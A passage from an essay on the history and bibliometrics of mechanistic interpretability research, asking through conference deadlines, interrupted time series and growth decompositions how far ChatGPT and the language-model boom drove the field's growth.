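Neither statement is conclusive. Authors often begin a paper by stressing how widely used their subject is, regardless of why they chose it. Amodei wrote years later as the head of a company that sells language models, and in the same essay he says that Anthropic hopes to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" is harder to separate from GPT-3, because eight of its 25 authors, including Amodei, also wrote the GPT-3 paper. They had helped build the model, so they didn't need to read about it or wait for public interest. People inside OpenAI also knew about GPT-3 before 28 May 2020, which limits how well its release date works as a boundary. Olah's work on image circuits avoids this problem only because it goes back to 2018.

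#### Safety

The safety motive is older than the boom. Olah co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and the host of the 80,000 Hours interview says he had worked on alignment in some form for about eight years. When asked why people should want to understand neural networks, Olah cited his concern about deploying them where the stakes are high. He was also curious about them, and said that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what these networks do, biologists would fight for the right to study it.

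But his examples of what networks can do were classifying images and translating text. His worry and curiosity apply to neural networks in general, and he had acted on both for years by studying image models. They explain why he did interpretability research, but they can't by themselves explain why he changed models in 2021. Language models must have suited the same concern better, and the interview contains a hint as to why. Several listeners had sent in questions about other kinds of model, and the host suggested that a system like GPT-3, which can write an essay from an opening paragraph, was closer than an image classifier to the work AI would later do.

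#### Convenience

Anthropic was a convenient place to study language models. In their contribution notes, Elhage and colleagues state that access to models, including large ones, made all their interpretability research possible. Most of Anthropic's technical staff had contributed to the systems that trained those models. The company also had its own computing cluster and Garcon, a software library for inspecting the activations of models of any size. Few people elsewhere had anything comparable in 2021.

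On the other hand, the switch made the research harder. An image network applies the same detector at every position in the picture, which greatly reduces the number of different neurons a researcher has to examine, and Olah's team had relied heavily on this. Transformers have attention heads, which are unlike anything in InceptionV1, so the team had to rethink its methods. The team also found neurons in language models much harder to interpret. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the first language circuits had seemed "quite easy", but the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood at that point had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

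The team would probably have stayed with images, where its methods already worked, if ease had been decisive. The move to language models is fairly good evidence of demand by Mowery and Rosenberg's standard, which requires that people want more of something at the same price. The safety concern came first, and powerful language models then changed what people with that concern wanted to understand. Convenience helps explain why this team could act on that interest so early.

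The shift from images to language is much weaker evidence that demand made the field grow, because researchers can change subjects without publishing more papers. The shift contributed to growth only if it drew in people who would otherwise have done something else, or if language work turned out to be easier for others to join.

### Publication lag and the 2023 deadlines

Elhage and colleagues worked on their framework for about a year before publishing it. Such lags are common, so a paper's date is a poor guide to what prompted it. Conferences add a further delay because authors submit papers several months before the event.

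The table lists the full-paper deadlines for five large conferences in 2023. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS cover machine learning in general, and ACL and EMNLP cover natural language processing.

| Conference | Submission deadline | Time from ChatGPT's release | Conference held |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | 28 September 2022 | 9 weeks before | May 2023 |
| ACL 2023 | 20 January 2023 | 7 weeks after | July 2023 |
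| ICML 2023 | 26 January 2023 | 8 weeks after | July 2023 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 17 May 2023 | 24 weeks after | December 2023 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 23 June 2023 | 29 weeks after | December 2023 |

No paper at ICLR 2023 can have started as a response to ChatGPT. A team that had an idea on the day of ChatGPT's release would have had less than two months, including the Christmas holidays, to run the experiments and write the paper for ACL or ICML. Some teams can work that fast, especially if they only have to redirect an existing project, but most of the interpretability papers at those two conferences must have begun earlier. Of the five conferences, NeurIPS and EMNLP, both held in December, were the first where responses to ChatGPT could plausibly make up a large part of the programme. A bar labelled "2023" on a chart of conference papers therefore combines work mostly from before ChatGPT, at the earlier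 conferences, with a good deal of work from after it, at the December ones.

Conference dates are especially misleading for ICLR 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe list the papers by Wang and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues among the first that the mechanistic community published at academic conferences. Both teams submitted their papers two months before ChatGPT's release, but the papers appeared at ICLR in May 2023, five months after it. Someone who dates papers by conference might well connect mechanistic interpretability's arrival in academia to ChatGPT.

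The conference date of the ROME paper makes it look much newer than it is. Meng and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2022, which was in session on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the paper had already been public for more than nine months.

Preprints, which authors post online without waiting for a conference, reduce the lag but don't remove it. Olsson and colleagues published their paper on Anthropic's website on 8 March 2022 and posted it to the main preprint server on 24 September, 200 days later. Both dates fall between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so the delay doesn't change which period the paper is counted in. But a paper that went online on 1 June 2022 and reached the preprint server after the same delay would be dated 18 December 2022, and a count based on preprints would wrongly place it after ChatGPT.

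The remedy is to record three dates for each work: its first public appearance, its first preprint, and the deadline of the conference that accepted it. Nothing that happened after the earliest of these dates can have caused the work. For Nanda and colleagues' paper, the earliest date is August 2022, when the work appeared in a forum post. The preprint followed in January 2023 and the conference in May. A mention of ChatGPT in a paper is no substitute for these dates, because authors may have added it while revising the paper after submission.

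The lag is even longer for people new to the field. Suppose a student becomes curious about language models in December 2022 because of ChatGPT, then spends three months learning the methods and six months on a first project. The student finishes in September 2023, in time for the ICLR 2024 deadline on September 28, and presents the paper in May 2024, almost a year and a half after ChatGPT's release.

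## Testing for a change after ChatGPT

ChatGPT came too late to start mechanistic interpretability, but it may have made the field grow faster. The simplest check is to compare the average number of papers per year before and after the release, but in a growing field the later average is always higher. The imaginary field that doubles every year from 5 papers in 2020 averages about 12 papers a year from 2020 to 2022 and about 93 a year from 2023 to 2025, even though its growth rate never changes. *RITS*, a paper presenting software for evaluating health programmes, warns that comparing averages does not properly account for pre-existing trends.

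Public health researchers often use an interrupted time series instead to judge the effects of events such as a new clinical therapy or a national law. They fit a trend to the data from before the event, extend it to estimate what would have happened without the event, and compare that estimate with the later data.

### The equation

Research fields tend to grow by a percentage each year, which makes the trend a curve. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, so a common equation for counts is

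log(count) = a + b·time + c·after + d·(time since event)·after

where "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The last two terms therefore play no part in the earlier period, when a sets the starting level and b the growth rate. The jump at the event is c, and the change in the growth rate is d. With natural logarithms, raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient turns it into a multiplier. If eᶜ is 1.5, the count immediately after the event is 1.5 times what the old trend predicts. If eᵈ is 1.25, the yearly growth factor is 1.25 times what it was.

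Suppose a field publishes 100 papers in a year and grows by 20 per cent annually, so the trend predicts 173 papers three years later. In that third year, an event has the two effects above. The field publishes 259 papers instead of 173, and its annual growth rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The next year it publishes 389, compared with 207 under the old trend.

*Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis*, which sets out the equation without logarithms, obtains the no-event prediction by setting "after" to zero throughout. It also allows researchers to leave out c or d if they expect only a jump or only a change in growth. For ChatGPT, the choice depends on who is thought to have responded. Researchers who already had the skills could have switched topics within months, which would produce a jump. Students would have needed training first, so their arrival would produce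 faster growth. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, consider it essential to decide on the expected effect in advance and note that many studies don't.

The method works best when an event has a clear date and soon reaches everyone it is meant to affect. For example, *Assessment of effectiveness of DAMaN* describes a plan to apply it to a malaria programme that the Indian state of Odisha rolled out in 2017, using monthly case counts from local health centres. ChatGPT has a clear release date, but researchers tried it and changed their plans in response at very different times.

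### Months or years, lag and baseline

Monthly counts of preprints on arXiv, the main preprint server, provide 72 data points for 2020 to 2025, compared with 6 for yearly conference counts. But a small field publishes too few papers per month for monthly counts to be reliable. One search for interpretability preprints, described below, found only 34 in all of 2020, fewer than three a month, and chance alone could easily turn three into one or five. Monthly counts also rise and fall with conference deadlines. Neighbouring months tend to have similar counts (autocorrelation), so 72 months hold less information than 72 independent measurements would. Quarterly counts are a reasonable compromise for interpretability. Yearly conference counts cover only peer-reviewed papers, which is an advantage, but the 2023 count mixes work from before and after ChatGPT's release.

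The next decision is how much lag to allow. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowMe Paper Radar*, fit growth rates to monthly computer science submissions and put the boundary between two periods at January 2023, one month after ChatGPT. That is too early to test ChatGPT's effect on interpretability, because it leaves newcomers no time to learn the methods. With conference data, it makes sense to treat 2023 as a transition year and start the later period in 2024. Researchers should choose the lag before looking at the counts, because anyone who tries several lags and reports the one with the biggest gap will eventually mistake noise for a break.

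The baseline's start date matters even more. A baseline that begins in 2020 counts any effect of GPT-3 as normal growth. The gap after 2022 then measures only what ChatGPT added, and could be small even if the language-model boom as a whole had a large effect. Starting before GPT-3 would avoid this, but the counts from those years are so small that a few papers can change the trend.

### A worked example with AI safety papers

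A public tracker released in 2026 gives yearly counts of AI safety research, which includes interpretability. For the tracker, a language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, using their titles and abstracts. The four classes were AI safety, with an emphasis on advanced models and misaligned goals; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each of the 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 subfields.

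| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The simplest trend uses only the first and last years of the baseline. From 2020 to 2022 the count rose from 26 to 48 papers, a factor of 1.85. Another two years at that rate would give 48 × 1.85, or about 89 papers, in 2024. The actual number was 370, 4.2 times the trend.

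Adding 2019 to the baseline changes the answer considerably. The number of papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 48 in 2022, a factor of about 1.75 a year. At that rate there would have been 147 papers in 2024, and the actual number is only 2.5 times that.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual papers | 101 | 370 | 744 |
| Trend from 2020–2022 | 65 | 89 | 120 |
| Actual ÷ trend | 1.5 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
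| Trend from 2019–2022 | 84 | 147 | 256 |
| Actual ÷ trend | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

A regression line, which uses every year of the baseline, gives similar predictions for 2024 (150 papers if the baseline starts in 2019 and 85 if it starts in 2020). So the result depends little on how the line is drawn but heavily on the starting year. The nine papers from 2019 have far too much influence. With three more papers that year, the longer baseline would predict 121 papers in 2024, and with three fewer it would predict 192, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.1.

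Fitting the full equation to 2020–2022 and 2024–2025 gives a 4.4-fold jump and a rise in the yearly growth factor from 1.36 to 2.01. These figures are less precise than they look, because the equation has four coefficients and is fitted to only five data points. It would fit almost any data closely, so the margins of error mean very little.

Part of the gap exists because the conferences accepted more papers. The Odisha study adds log(population) to its equation for a similar reason, since a larger population will have more malaria cases even if the risk stays the same. Adding the log of the total number of accepted papers here amounts to fitting the trend to the share column. The 2024 figure then falls from 4.2 to 3.2 times the trend with the 2020 baseline, and from 2.5 to 2.1 times with the 2019 baseline.

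The shares also make 2026 usable, because the tracker found similar shares at all three conferences. Safety's share of papers grew by a factor of 1.4 in 2022, 1.6 in 2023, 2.7 in 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 1.4 in 2026. The share jumped within about a year and then returned to roughly its pre-ChatGPT growth rate, which corresponds to a large c and a very small d in the equation.

Part of that jump may be relabelling. The classifier uses only titles and abstracts to separate safety papers from a neighbouring class that includes explainability, and the tracker's makers call the boundary fuzzy. The same interpretability experiment could be put in either class, depending on whether the abstract mentions the risks of advanced AI, so the count would rise if more authors began to mention them.

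### The same test on interpretability

The total number of AI safety papers could jump without any change in the growth of interpretability research. Interpretability is the tracker's largest subfield, with 657 papers over the whole period, or 28 per cent of the total. In 2023 it overtook adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model, which had been the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability can therefore account for at most half of the papers from those years, so at least three-quarters of its 657 papers must date from 2024 or later. But rapid steady growth would also put most of the papers in the last few years, so this isn't evidence of a break.

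A separate count of arXiv preprints is more useful. It covers papers on mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing, found by searching titles and abstracts. The search terms don't include "interpretability" on its own because that term had returned papers from all over machine learning.

| Year | Interpretability preprints | Growth on the year before | Trend from 2020–2022 | Actual ÷ trend |
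|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | | | |
| 2021 | 69 | 2.0 times | | |
| 2022 | 81 | 1.2 times | | |
| 2023 | 125 | 1.5 times | 125 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 257 | 2.1 times | 193 | 1.3 |
| 2025 | 657 | 2.6 times | 298 | 2.2 |

Interpretability research was exactly on its earlier trend in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT, then rose to 1.3 times the trend in 2024 and 2.2 times in 2025. If the baseline includes only 2021 and 2022, the ratios for the three years are 1.3, 2.3 and 5.0, so here too the result depends heavily on one early year.

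Researchers use a placebo test, which runs the same test on a date when nothing relevant happened, to find out how large a gap can arise by chance. The number of interpretability preprints doubled from 2020 to 2021. Extending that growth gives 140 preprints in 2022, but there were 81, or 0.58 times the prediction. ChatGPT can't have caused this gap, because almost all of 2022 was before its release. The gap is also proportionally larger than the one in 2024, so the 2024 figure on its own is poor evidence that anything changed. The 2025 figure is more convincing, but by then the trend is three years old and rests on three data points.

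The preprint series doesn't have the shape of the safety series either. It has no single jump, and its growth has sped up every year since 2022. If a series curves upwards on a logarithmic scale, a straight line fitted to any early part will fall short later, and an interrupted time series analysis will show a break wherever the researcher looks for one. Suppose the break came at the end of 2023, when sparse autoencoders were new. A baseline from 2021 to 2023 predicts 168 preprints in 2024, and the actual count was 1.5 times that. A break there fits better than one at ChatGPT's release, where the ratio after one year was 1.0, but with so few data points the comparison is only suggestive.

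The search terms probably exaggerate the later growth. Few papers used the phrase "sparse autoencoder" for this kind of interpretability work before 2023, so the search likely finds a larger share of the relevant papers in 2024 and 2025 than in 2020.

### Why the jump came in 2024

At the three conferences in the tracker, the number of safety papers doubled in 2023 and then more than tripled in 2024. Conference deadlines could explain why the larger increase came in 2024, because NeurIPS was the only one of the three late enough in 2023 to include many responses to ChatGPT. If deadlines fully explain the delay, preprints should have surged before conference papers did.

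Preprints did not surge much earlier than conference papers. A wider search of arXiv for AI safety research, counting each preprint once, found 351 in 2021, 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. The count grew by a factor of 2.1 in 2023, the same as for conference papers, and by 2.5 in 2024, its fastest year. Conference delays may explain why the 2024 jump was larger at the conferences, but not why preprints also grew fastest that year.

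Research on language models in general responded sooner. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) counted 2,027 language-model papers at 77 computer science and engineering conferences in 2022 and 3,854 in 2023. That was a 90 per cent increase, and the count rose another 84 per cent in 2024. Those conferences also had submission deadlines, yet the number of papers still rose sharply in 2023. One possible reason is that many researchers already knew how to work with language models and could do more of it, while safety and interpretability research had to attract people from elsewhere and train them. In that case, the lag comes from the time spent learning rather than publishing, and it could easily last more than a year.

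*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), gives a different date for the surge. ETO used a machine-learning classifier to find AI safety articles in a database of hundreds of millions of publications. It found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, with an especially big jump in 2023. ETO's definition of AI safety is deliberately very broad and includes security and related concerns, so the count covers many researchers who could respond to ChatGPT without changing fields. The jump seems to come earlier under wider definitions, which also suggests a learning lag, but this is only a guess because the definitions differ in many other ways.

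The demand explanation is harder to test if demand could take anywhere from two months to two years to have an effect. A rise in 2023, 2024 or even 2025 would then support the explanation, but so much else happened in those years that almost any rise would have several possible causes.

### What else happened in 2023

An interrupted time series analysis estimates the size of a change and, with enough data, its date. We can attribute the change to an event only if we assume that nothing else affected the count at about the same time. That assumption doesn't hold here, because many other things affected the count in the first eleven months after ChatGPT's release.

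| Date | Event | How it could raise the count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | Meta makes its LLaMA models available to researchers | Easier supply |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Demand |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models | Safety concern |
| 3 April 2023 | The research group EleutherAI describes Pythia, a set of open models with saved copies from throughout training | Easier supply |
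| 30 May 2023 | Leading AI researchers and executives sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI | Safety concern |
| Mid-2023 | Mechanistic interpretability researchers begin to publish more at academic conferences | A change in where work appears |
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces a team to work on controlling superhuman AI, with a fifth of its computing power | Money, safety concern |
| 18 July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 for free download | Easier supply |
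| 15 September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues post results from sparse autoencoders on language models | A breakthrough method |
| 4 October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic publish theirs | A breakthrough method |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, and Britain announces an AI safety institute | Demand, money, safety concern |

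Yearly counts group all of these events together. Monthly counts wouldn't separate them either, because LLaMA came out only 86 days after ChatGPT and nobody knows the lag between an event and the resulting papers that precisely. A paper from early 2024 could have resulted from any of the first eight events in the table, from ChatGPT itself, or from several of them together.

Adding a term to the equation for each event wouldn't isolate ChatGPT's effect, even with enough data, because ChatGPT partly caused some of these events. Governments would have been less likely to hold a summit on AI safety in 2023 if ChatGPT hadn't made AI a political issue. Any interpretability research that resulted from the summit is therefore part of ChatGPT's effect, and a separate term for the summit would wrongly subtract it. Sparse autoencoders, however, would probably have appeared at some point anyway, because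 they addressed superposition, a problem that researchers were already studying before ChatGPT. At least some of their effect should be subtracted, but researchers can't tell from a series of paper counts which events to treat this way.

ChatGPT could also have raised the count of interpretability papers by making papers quicker to write, without increasing interest in neural networks. Chen and colleagues argue that language models let researchers turn ideas into preprints ever faster. They report that computer science submissions to arXiv were 36.5 per cent higher in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, though they don't establish how much of the rise came from AI assistance. If AI speeds up writing equally in all fields, using interpretability's share of papers instead of its count removes the effect.

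Abrupt growth is also fairly common in AI research, with or without a famous product. Khanbayov and Kurban counted about 128 papers on diffusion models at five large conferences in 2022 and about 757 in 2023. These models, which people use mainly to generate images, start from random noise and remove it step by step. An interrupted time series with ChatGPT as the event would show a huge effect on this topic, although Khanbayov and Kurban date its rise from an influential method paper of 2020. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, grew smoothly at the same conferences over the same years.

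## Comparing with the growth of language-model research as a whole

A research topic can grow just because the field around it grows. If papers on language models quadruple and papers on their internals quadruple too, interpretability has kept the same share of a larger literature. If interpretability grew faster than language-model research as a whole, something else must explain the difference, such as a stronger desire to understand the models or better methods for doing so.

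### Five conferences, 2017 to 2025

Khanbayov and Kurban provide the most convenient figures, because they counted both topics in the same set of papers. They collected 80,814 papers accepted at ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2017 to 2025. Their software extracted key phrases from titles and author keywords, favouring phrases close in meaning to the text as a whole. They then merged variants such as "LLM" and "large language models" into one topic.

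| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 | 1.63 |
| Papers with a language-model keyword | 944 | – | 3,720 | 3.94 |
| Papers with the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" | 13 | 27 | 100 | 7.69 |

Mechanistic interpretability therefore grew almost twice as fast as language-model research over these two years, but it still made up only half a per cent of all papers in 2025.

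The growth figure may be high partly by chance. Khanbayov and Kurban published yearly counts only for ten promising topics, and their stated threshold for that list was growth of at least 3.5 times between 2024 and 2025. Mechanistic interpretability grew 3.7 times. With 90 papers in 2025 instead of 100, it would have missed the threshold, and its yearly counts might not have been published.

### Splitting the growth into three factors

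Write N for the number of all papers, L for the number with a language-model keyword and M for the number on mechanistic interpretability. Then

M = N × (L ÷ N) × (M ÷ L)

This is true by definition, since N and L cancel. It means that M can grow in three ways: the conferences publish more papers, a larger share of the papers concerns language models, or there are more mechanistic papers for each language-model paper. The language-model share rose from 7.8 to 18.8 per cent between 2023 and 2025, a factor of 2.41. The number of mechanistic papers per 100 language-model papers rose from 1.4 to 2.7, a factor of 1.95. Together with the growth in all papers, this gives

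7.69 = 1.63 × 2.41 × 1.95

How many of the 87 extra papers are attributed to each factor depends on the order in which the factors change. If the conferences grow first, then the language-model share, then the number of mechanistic papers per language-model paper, the count rises from 13 to 21, then to 51, then to 100. The increase in mechanistic papers per language-model paper then accounts for 49 of the extra papers, or 56 per cent. In the reverse order, it accounts for only 12, or 14 per cent.

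Taking logarithms removes the problem because it turns the product into a sum, in which order doesn't matter. Each factor's accounting share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total growth.

| Factor | Growth | Natural logarithm | Accounting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More papers overall | 1.63 | 0.49 | 24% |
| A larger share on language models | 2.41 | 0.88 | 43% |
| More mechanistic papers per language-model paper | 1.95 | 0.67 | 33% |
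| Total | 7.69 | 2.04 | 100% |

So about two-thirds of the growth, measured this way, matches the growth of language-model research, and one-third goes beyond it.

The last factor is very uncertain because it starts from only 13 papers. If papers arrive independently and at random, the standard error of its logarithm is about √(1/13 + 1/100), or 0.29. (The language-model counts are large enough to ignore here.) The 95 per cent interval for the logarithm is 0.09 to 1.25, which puts the factor between 1.1 and 3.5 and its accounting share between 6 and 48 per cent. Mechanistic interpretability probably did outgrow research on language models, but it may have done so only slightly. The interval accounts only for random variation. If the keyword caught a larger fraction of the relevant papers in 2025 than in 2023, for instance because of relabelling, the factor is too high.

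A smaller problem with the total is that the ACL column probably includes papers from outside the main track. Khanbayov and Kurban report 2,755 main-track papers at ACL in 2024. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, count 865 long papers in that year's main conference, and short papers are unlikely to account for the difference of nearly 1,900. Leaving ACL out of the totals changes the first factor only from 1.63 to 1.69, so the result doesn't depend on it. The ICLR column looks sound, since Khanbayov and Kurban have 3,703 papers for 2025 and ICLR (2026) gives 3,704.

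### Why the shares are not causal effects

The formula can be applied to any topic. In the same dataset and over the same two years, for example, papers on video generation rose from 4 to 84. The formula attributes 29 per cent of that growth to the larger share of papers on language models, but this does not show that language models caused that part of the growth. The calculation uses no information about why people wrote the papers, or even about how the papers in M relate to those in L.

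The connection is closer for mechanistic interpretability, but not every paper in M concerns a language model. Sawant and Krejčí, for example, include vision transformers, which process images, and vision-language-action models, which control robots. If 3 of the 13 papers in 2023 and 40 of the 100 in 2025 had studied other kinds of model, mechanistic papers on language models would have grown sixfold instead of 7.7-fold, and the last factor would fall from 1.95 to 1.52. Khanbayov and Kurban don't report how many papers carry both keywords, but their per-paper topic labels are public, so the number would be easy to find.

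The boom can also raise the last factor, M ÷ L, through demand, so its effect may not be limited to the first two. If a company deploys a language model and its researchers become worried about what is going on inside it, they may write a mechanistic paper instead of one about training, which raises M ÷ L. But a new method such as the sparse autoencoder would raise M ÷ L too. Demand and supply therefore compete most directly as explanations for this factor, which accounts for one-third of the growth, and the decomposition can't separate their contributions.

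The boom may even account for part of the first factor. Ma and colleagues attribute the surge in submissions to NLP research largely to language models. Long-paper submissions to ACL rose from 692 in 2015 to 4,407 in 2024. The number of accepted papers depends both on how much research people do and on how many papers conferences are willing to take. ICLR received 19,525 submissions for 2026, up from 11,603 the year before, and cut its acceptance rate from 32 to 27 per cent.

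The result also depends on which conferences are counted. Between 2023 and 2025, the vision conference CVPR grew by a factor of 1.22, while ICLR grew by a factor of 2.35. Mechanistic interpretability papers appeared at three of the five conferences in 2025. If these were the general machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), as seems likely, the relevant growth factor for all papers is 1.86, and the first factor's accounting share rises from 24 to 30 per cent.

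No decomposition of these figures could show what ChatGPT changed, because they begin in 2023 and include no earlier period for comparison. Given the submission deadlines, work on some of the 13 papers from that first year probably began before ChatGPT's release.

### The claim that demand is "endogenous to the LLM explosion"

Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the demand for mechanistic interpretability to the boom itself, calling it "endogenous to the LLM explosion". In their account, companies and public bodies use large models in medicine, legal reasoning and national security, where knowing why a model gave a certain answer becomes a safety and regulatory requirement. The pressure to understand models therefore grows as they become larger and more consequential.

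This is plausible, and it is purely a demand explanation, but they don't measure demand. They don't count papers whose authors mention regulation or deployment, check whether research concentrates on widely used models, or compare the interpretability of language models with that of image models. Their evidence is that the topic reached 100 papers, grew 3.7-fold in a year and appeared at three conferences, and that no similar topic shrank to offset that growth.

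The most useful of these observations is that no similar topic shrank. A decline in papers on probing, for example, would suggest that researchers had only moved to mechanistic interpretability or relabelled their work. However, Khanbayov and Kurban don't name the topics they considered similar. Relabelling could also happen without any visible decline, because a growing topic can lose papers to a new name and still have more papers than the year before.

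Growth of 3.7 times in one year isn't distinctive either. In the same list, flow matching, a technique for training generative models, grew 3.9-fold, from 30 to 118 papers. State space models, an alternative to the transformer that handles long inputs with less computation, grew 3.8-fold. Both grew this fast without regulators' demand for explanations, so the growth rate alone doesn't show the cause.

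Khanbayov and Kurban are more careful elsewhere in the paper. They say that the growth in all papers is consistent with rising investment and a larger research community, but that identifying causes is beyond the scope of their analysis. The claim about interpretability appears among their forecasts of topics to watch, as a reason to expect more growth. They argue that the language-model boom sustains mechanistic interpretability but does not include it. They therefore expect the topic to grow more gradually and for longer, perhaps reaching 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027.

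That forecast can be checked, but the result wouldn't establish what caused the growth. Three hundred papers in 2027 would fit endogenous demand, but also cheaper tools or a field whose success attracts more research. A better test would compare places where language models spread at different speeds, for example by checking whether interpretability grew more among researchers whose institutions had to justify their use of a model.

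### Other counts of language-model papers

The conference figures don't go back far enough to show whether interpretability was gaining on language-model research before 2023. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* provides a longer series, covering 77 computer science conferences from 2019 to 2024. A language model identified the relevant papers from their titles and abstracts. Their number rose from 503 in 2019 to 2,027 in 2022, a fourfold increase before ChatGPT could have had any effect.

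*A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2023) also found steady growth before ChatGPT. Its search of the Web of Science returned 5,752 publications up to 20 February 2023. The results include papers on BERT, so a good deal of the work is on models that most people would no longer call large.

A third source is *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is about research on the limitations of large language models. It started with about 227,000 preprints from four AI-related arXiv categories, dated January 2022 to March 2025, and kept those with at least one of 90 language-model keywords in the title or abstract. This filter is generous, since a language model that rated the remaining preprints classed about a fifth as not mentioning large language models at all.

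The next table compares both series with the number of interpretability preprints on arXiv, which rose from 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. The 2025 figure for language-model preprints is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the first-quarter count of 8,688 by four.

| Year | Interpretability preprints | Language-model papers, 77 conferences | Interpretability per 100 | Language-model preprints | Interpretability per 100 |
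|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 1,105 | 3.1 | – | – |
| 2021 | 69 | 1,595 | 4.3 | – | – |
| 2022 | 81 | 2,027 | 4.0 | 5,726 | 1.4 |
| 2023 | 125 | 3,854 | 3.2 | 13,361 | 0.9 |
| 2024 | 257 | 7,109 | 3.6 | 27,700 | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 657 | – | – | about 34,800 | 1.9 |

The two ratios have different levels because their denominators cover different papers, and one compares preprints with conference papers, which come out later, so only their changes over time are very informative. From 2020 to 2024, a period that includes the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, interpretability preprints grew 7.6-fold and language-model conference papers grew 6.4-fold, which is nearly the same pace. In 2023, interpretability grew more slowly than language-model research on both measures. Almost all of its gain relative to language-model research came in 2025.

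Splitting the preprint growth into the same three factors shows how much the starting year matters. Accounting shares are in brackets.

| Series and period | Total growth | More papers overall | Larger share on language models | More interpretability per language-model paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five conferences, 2023–2025 | 7.7 | 1.63 (24%) | 2.41 (43%) | 1.95 (33%) |
| Preprints, 2023–2025 | 5.3 | 1.38 (19%) | 1.89 (38%) | 2.02 (42%) |
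| Preprints, 2022–2025 | 8.1 | 1.73 (26%) | 3.50 (60%) | 1.34 (14%) |
| Preprints, 2022–2024 | 3.2 | 1.63 (42%) | 2.97 (94%) | 0.66 (−37%) |

Over the same two years, the preprints give nearly the same last factor as the conferences, 2.02 against 1.95. The two results are only partly independent, because researchers also post many conference papers on arXiv. The agreement is still somewhat reassuring, since the preprint search used a wider set of terms and its figure starts from 125 papers instead of 13. But the ratio was lowest in 2023. Starting in 2022 instead, before ChatGPT could have affected much of the count, cuts the last factor to 1.34 and its accounting share to 14 per cent. From 2022 to 2024, the share is negative, because interpretability grew more slowly than language-model research.

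The preprint figures for 2025 are extrapolated from the first quarter at a constant rate. If language-model preprints kept increasing, as they had in every earlier year, the true number is above 34,800 and the last factor is lower than shown. The keyword filter probably also makes that factor too high. Kostikova and colleagues used a language model to remove false hits and found that the share of arXiv papers on large language models grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and early 2025. They appear to have measured from the start of 2022 rather than from the year's average, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the 3.5 in the table. But much of the gap may come from older papers that matched a keyword without being about these models.

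The conference keywords seem to have the opposite fault of missing many early papers. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 language-model papers a year at all five conferences combined through 2022, whereas the filter used by Kostikova and colleagues passed 437 papers in 2022 from ACL and ICLR alone. False hits probably don't explain the whole gap. If the keywords missed fewer papers by 2025, once "large language model" had become the standard keyword, language-model research grew less than fourfold from 2023 and interpretability outgrew it by more than a factor of 1.95.

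Sources differ even more in what they label as interpretability. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026), a personal blog's survey of one conference, put 415 papers under "mechanistic interpretability / representation analysis". That was 18.4 per cent of the language-model papers, compared with 2.7 per cent at the five conferences a year earlier. The broader label is a much more likely reason for this roughly sevenfold difference than real growth in one year. PIRA Blog also lets a paper belong to several themes. Sources also differ on the number of language-model papers at ICLR 2026. The blog's percentages imply about 2,260, while Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists 1,053 with the keyword "Large Language Models". Combining a mechanistic interpretability count from one source with a language-model count from another year or method can therefore produce very different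 growth rates, depending on the sources chosen.

Counting only papers that use a narrow label can also exaggerate growth. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's Web of Science counts for the exact phrase "mechanistic interpretability" rose 7.7-fold between 2022 and 2024, from 3 to 23, while the wider preprint search, which includes probing and sparse autoencoders, rose only 3.2-fold. Language-model papers at the 77 conferences rose 3.5-fold. Whether mechanistic interpretability grew faster than language-model research in those two years therefore depends on whether older kinds of work on model internals are counted. Three papers are a very weak baseline, but the exact phrase would be expected to grow faster than the wider search if researchers had started using the new label for older kinds of work.

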